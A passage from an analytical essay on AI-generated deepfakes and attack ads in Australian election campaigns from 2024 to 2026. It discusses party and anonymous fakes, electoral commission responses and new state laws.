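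The Crisafulli government has been much tougher on intimate deepfakes. In April 2026 it announced a new offence of using digital technology to create intimate images of someone without their consent, with a proposed maximum of three years in prison. According to *Crisafulli Government to criminalise AI 'deepfake' abuse* (2026), the offence would cover AI-generated people who closely resemble an identifiable real person. It would not cover the Miles video, which shows him dancing fully clothed.

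The harm in the two cases is hardly comparable, but the planned offence shows what a law covering the Miles clip might look like. That offence depends on whether the person depicted consented, not on whether viewers were fooled. A consent rule for election material would have covered the LNP's video despite the label, and federal Labor's video of Dutton too if it applied to federal campaigns. It would also let politicians block satire of themselves unless it had an exception for parody, and the LNP would then have had a good chance of arguing that its clip qualified.

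## Did AI-made attack ads become normal in Australian elections?

By the federal election of May 2025, AI-made posts were a normal part of Australian campaigning, but the major parties mostly used AI to make talking animals and toy figures, and did not make realistic fakes of each other. Such fakes returned in the Victorian campaign of late 2026, more than two years after Miles called the LNP's clip a turning point. In the meantime, anonymous people had made fakes that were much more deceptive than the LNP's video.

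### The rest of the Queensland campaign

Queensland Labor kept up its own attacks on TikTok, apparently without deepfakes. Meacham reports in *Labor TikTok video labelled a 'strange' personal attack* that MilesHQ, an account authorised by the party's state secretary, posted dozens of videos against Crisafulli and his policies. In them, Labor criticised him for living outside his electorate, claimed that the LNP would cut coal royalties and warned that abortion rights were at risk.

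The video that caused trouble showed Crisafulli on a couch, recording a podcast. Its caption read "wouldn't trust JD Vance or Crisafulli to sit on my couch". Vance, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president, had been the subject of a false and lewd internet rumour about a couch. Grantham told Meacham that negative campaigning was decades old, but that this video attacked Crisafulli "as a person, not as a politician", which she found "a little strange". Fiona Simpson, the LNP's integrity spokeswoman, called the account "desperate and juvenile". Kate Flanders, the Labor secretary, described it as a fan page that supporters sent videos to.

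The couch joke was arguably crueller than the dance, and all it took was a clip of Crisafulli and a caption.

Miles said that the account was not his team's work and that questions about it were for the Labor Party. A deepfake there would still have broken his pledge, because he had made it on behalf of Queensland Labor, not just his own office. Labor probably kept the pledge, at least on this account. Simpson complained about the account's tone, and she would have had good reason to point out a Labor deepfake because her own party had been criticised for one. But this evidence is limited, because the news story describes only a handful of the account's dozens of videos.

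The LNP used AI far more in its ordinary advertising than in the Miles video. Its digital agency, Topham Guerin, boasted after the election that it had made 744 paid ads, including 465 videos, and that AI tools had helped it produce more than half of the videos quickly. Leon and Scully quote this claim in *Satire and social media*, a study of political humour in the 2025 federal campaign, with some scepticism because the agency was selling its services. If the claim is accurate, the LNP ran at least 233 AI-assisted video ads, many of them about local issues in marginal seats. The agency did not say that any of them faked a politician.

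The LNP won 52 of the 93 seats on 26 October, and Labor won 36. Four years earlier Labor had won 52 and the LNP 34. After preferences (voters' second and later choices), the LNP had about 53.8 per cent of the vote to Labor's 46.2. No evidence ties this result to the July clip. Topham Guerin, which had a commercial interest in crediting AI with the win, based its argument for AI's role on the number of ads, their local targeting and the use of video.

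### From a lookalike to a deepfake

Another conservative party used a deepfake of an opponent before Queensland voted. The Canberra Liberals were trying to unseat Andrew Barr, the Labor chief minister of the ACT, at an election on 19 October 2024, but Labor stayed in office. The Liberals' commercial showed a deepfake of Barr, and an AI-generated voice told viewers about Bob, who votes for the same party every time. The ad ended with the line "After 20 years of broken promises - we're not happy Andrew." Topham Guerin also made this ad. 9News called it Australia's first political ad created entirely with AI, and Topham Guerin (2024) repeats that description on its website.

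The Canberra Liberals had first looked for a human lookalike to play Barr in campaign ads. In August 2024 the local news site Riotact joked that they were at least giving a local actor a gig instead of using an AI double, and wondered whether they were copying the LNP's attack on Miles.

The Queensland clip may have influenced the Canberra Liberals. It was only weeks old at the time, and by October they had an AI double of Barr. But their advertisement for a lookalike suggests that they wanted a fake Barr on screen however it was made, and AI could supply one without an actor. The two parties also shared an agency, Topham Guerin, that was keen on AI. That is a more direct link between them than a TikTok with 30,000 views, though the agency is not known to have made the Miles clip.

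### Cats, mice and the federal campaign

In January 2025 Terry Flew, a professor of digital communications at the University of Sydney, predicted that the worst deepfakes of the coming federal campaign would come from the fringes, perhaps from lobby groups loosely tied to a party. He told Tariq, "You won't have the major political parties putting it out," and he was right about that election.

Labor posted an AI-generated video of an injured cat that takes its Medicare (public health insurance) card to a clinic and later reads a newspaper headlined "Medicare at risk under Peter Dutton". The soundtrack is a cat singing a Billie Eilish song. The Liberals used Tim Cheese, an AI-generated humanlike mouse that another TikTok user had invented, in their own videos. The Nightly's *AI-generated aliens and TikTok trends* also reported on AI-generated extraterrestrials.

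Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology told Hunter Valley News that these videos were more "weird and curious" than deceptive, and that Labor was not using AI "to deepfake Dutton or something like that". He worried more about genuine material that parties took out of context. He said the Liberals had reposted part of an interview with Greens senator Larissa Waters in a way that changed its meaning.

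Some of the AI posts were plainly attack ads. On 10 April Labor posted a picture of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as a boxed toy figure with his dog and a bánh mì. The Liberals replied the same day with a "Broken Promises Edition" of the toy, which had a "3 year lie guarantee" and a line saying rent had gone up 18 per cent. The complaint about rent was similar to the LNP's caption the year before, but the image was very different, since nobody could mistake a plastic figure for footage of the prime minister.

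Leon and Scully conclude that the political parties "avoided altogether" the deepfake imagery that commentators had feared after the Miles clip, and that ordinary satirists produced little of it. They examined TikTok videos from party accounts and from the top 100 results for each of six political hashtags, along with 1,128 memes, 516 of which came from parties' official Facebook and Instagram accounts. This is good evidence about Labor, the Liberals and the Greens, but weaker evidence about One Nation, smaller right-wing parties, independents and activist groups, because the study leaves out most of their many hundreds of images.

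Although the parties held back, they were willing to use AI tools. The Liberals promoted their promise to halve the tax on fuel with an ad made in the commercial AI generators Midjourney, Sora and Runway. Topham Guerin announced the fully AI-generated ad as "an Australian election first", although it had accepted much the same description of its Canberra commercial six months earlier. Leon and Scully say that the fuel ad "dropped like a stone" and that AI satire generally failed to take off. For example, one amateur's toy figure of Albanese, on a Facebook page called "Albo is a Joke", got 34 reactions and nine shares.

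Poor results like these need not put a party off, because the posts cost so little. Reed Fleming, who once ran digital operations for a Labor premier of Victoria, told Hunter Valley News that both major parties seemed to be posting in bulk and "seeing what sticks". He said perhaps one post in a hundred would reach a million or two people.

### A fake from nowhere

The deepfake that did spread in 2025 had no known connection to a party. It showed Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, a conservative senator from the Northern Territory, kissing Alan Jones, a retired radio host. *Senator targeted in deepfake kiss clip with Alan Jones* (Elmas, 2025) called it the campaign's first viral deepfake and reported that it had more than 250,000 views by the time AAP's fact-checkers debunked it. Another fake showed her kissing Dutton. AI experts found the videos impressive and hard to detect as fakes, although wrinkled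 skin suddenly turned smooth and some fingers were slightly deformed.

That was more than eight times the audience the Miles clip had reached when Miles spoke to reporters about it. Faking the kiss was also worse, because a viewer who believed it would have a false idea of the senator's private life, and there was no official party account for a journalist to contact.

Even so, the AEC was fairly relaxed going into the election. A spokesperson told Information Age that the commission had watched elections around the world in 2024 and was "not aware of many cases" in which AI had "genuinely fooled a voter". The spokesperson also said that dwelling on the risks could damage trust in democracy, and the AEC had made a similar argument the year before. The commission preferred not to single AI out, and reminded campaigners that the usual laws applied whether or not they used it.

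This was a reasonable reading of 2024, when many people had predicted far worse. Microsoft, which had an interest in reassuring people, reported the same from its own monitoring, though it added that fake voices had been the most convincing and the hardest to detect. But the AEC had also said that it lacked the resources and powers to monitor political deepfakes, so it might not have heard about voters who were fooled by one. It was also judging fakes by whether they had fooled anybody, and the Miles clip could make him look silly, as the LNP wanted, without fooling anyone.

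### Victoria and Tasmania in 2026

The restraint did not last. Before the Victorian election of 28 November 2026, the Liberals ran deepfake ads about the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, based on rumours that he sometimes napped during the working day. Labor published a Halloween ad with fakes of the Liberal leader, Jess Wilson, and Warren Pickering of the right-wing populist party One Nation, who supposedly threatened to "Americanise" the health system. One Nation launched its campaign with an AI-generated video that one critic described as a collection of racist tropes.

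Bill Browne lists these cases in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) and accuses politicians of "widespread and reckless" use of deepfakes. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which campaigns for truth in political advertising laws. His list of examples also cannot show how common deepfakes are. But both major parties made deepfakes of their opponents in a single campaign, which they had not done in the federal election 18 months earlier.

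The content had also changed. Nobody had suggested that Miles danced to Ne-Yo, so the LNP's video did not support any existing belief about him. The Carroll ads were based on a rumour that he naps, and fake footage can make a rumour look proven. In its Halloween ad, Labor attributed a health policy to its rivals, which is close to what Davis had worried about in the fake Kamala Harris audio. It is unclear whether the Victorian ads had AI labels, but viewers could not have learned from a label whether the rumour about Carroll was true or what Wilson would do to hospitals.

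In Tasmania, the Liberal minister Eric Abetz published an AI-generated video after the premier, Jeremy Rockliff, wrongly claimed that a public school was removing all references to Christmas from its end-of-year celebrations. The video showed a sad child who had practised the part of a shepherd before the school cancelled its nativity play. When critics said the scene was made up, Abetz posted a fake of himself playing basketball.

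Browne's piece in The Point calls both videos deepfakes. The word fits the basketball video, but the child in the shepherd video seems to have been invented, rather than Abetz's imitation of a real person. The shepherd video is still more troubling than the basketball video or the Miles clip, because it used a sad child to illustrate a false claim about a real school and came from a government minister. That makes Flew's prediction that the worst material would come from the fringes look less reliable.

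Anonymous fakes continued alongside the parties' work. In April 2026 social media users shared a picture of Jacinta Allan, then premier of Victoria, at a press conference in front of Palestinian and rainbow flags. *Victorian Premier targeted with false flag disinformation* (Driver, 2026) found that the flags were missing from genuine photos and that the picture still had an AI tool's watermark. In June a video appeared to show a voter swearing at Allan as she knocked on doors. Somebody had inserted the encounter into a real television report, according to *Premier's sweary doorstop confrontation is fake* (Banfield, 2026). These fakes are much closer to what Miles said he feared than any dancing video is, because they look like news and give no sign of being jokes.

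These examples provide little evidence about how AI attack ads affect votes. Two days before the Victorian election, Daffey (2026) wrote in *Ben Carroll makes last-ditch pitch ahead of Victorian state election* that, based on the polls, Labor would need a miracle to stay in government. As in Queensland, the trailing party had bigger problems than an opponent's AI videos.

The AEC's tone had changed by then. On 14 October 2026 the electoral commissioner, Jeff Pope, told a parliamentary committee that AI "amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity", including misinformation, foreign interference and threats against political figures. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, asked what the commission could do about a deepfake of the prime minister biting the head off a puppy. Pope replied that the commission could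 do nothing unless the fake misled people about how to cast a vote.

Pope suggested legally requiring labels on deepfakes. His predecessor, Tom Rogers, had also favoured this, but it is hard to reconcile with the commission's position in 2025 that AI needed no special treatment. Pope did not want the AEC to judge what was true, because people could then challenge its impartiality, and he warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication. Some states had already gone further. Ahead of its March 2026 election, South Australia banned deepfake election ads made without the subject's permission, as Region (2025) reported. New South Wales became the second jurisdiction to legislate, also in March 2026, according to NSW Parliament's *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*.

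### Did the LNP's clip start it?

The LNP's video was an early example of an AI-made attack ad in Australia, but it probably did not start the trend. Federal Labor had posted a video of Dutton dancing the month before, and Advance Australia had made a deepfake of a Queensland premier in 2020. "It looks like the trend is continuing," Browne said in the Australia Institute's response to the LNP's video. UTS also noted that AI-generated political content was growing in other countries, where the video is unlikely to have influenced campaigners.

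The 2025 federal election doesn't fit Miles's account well. If the LNP had broken a taboo in July 2024, that election, nine months later, was the obvious time for others to follow, with more money at stake and many of the same people involved. The Canberra Liberals followed within three months of the LNP's video, but the federal parties did not, although Leon and Scully show that they were well aware of what AI could do.

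Cheaper and better tools explain more of the spread of these ads than the LNP's example does. In July 2024 the LNP made one silent figure dance for 14 seconds. By October an agency could make a whole commercial with AI, including the voice, and by 2025 several companies sold software that could produce almost any scene from a written description. The tools also explain the anonymous fakes, whose makers did not need a political party to show them that it was acceptable. They suited some parties' existing habits too. In the 2019 federal campaign, Topham Guerin posted hundreds of crude negative memes on Facebook for the conservative side, on the theory that repetition eventually has an effect, and AI lets a campaign do the same with video.

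But tools cannot be the whole explanation, because they were better in April 2025 than in July 2024 and the federal parties still chose AI cats. The parties may have feared the kind of headlines the LNP got over Miles, in which case the clip's first effect was to discourage imitators. Or they may have judged that voters on TikTok punish anything that looks inauthentic. By late 2026 that caution had gone, at least in Victoria, perhaps because a year and a half of AI animals from official accounts had made a fake opponent seem like a small step. That is a guess, and nobody appears to have asked the campaign staff who made these decisions.

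Miles was therefore wrong about the timing, but closer to right about where campaigning was heading. In 2024 he could treat deepfakes as something his opponents made and Queensland Labor would not, but two years later Labor's Victorian branch was making them for its own election campaign.
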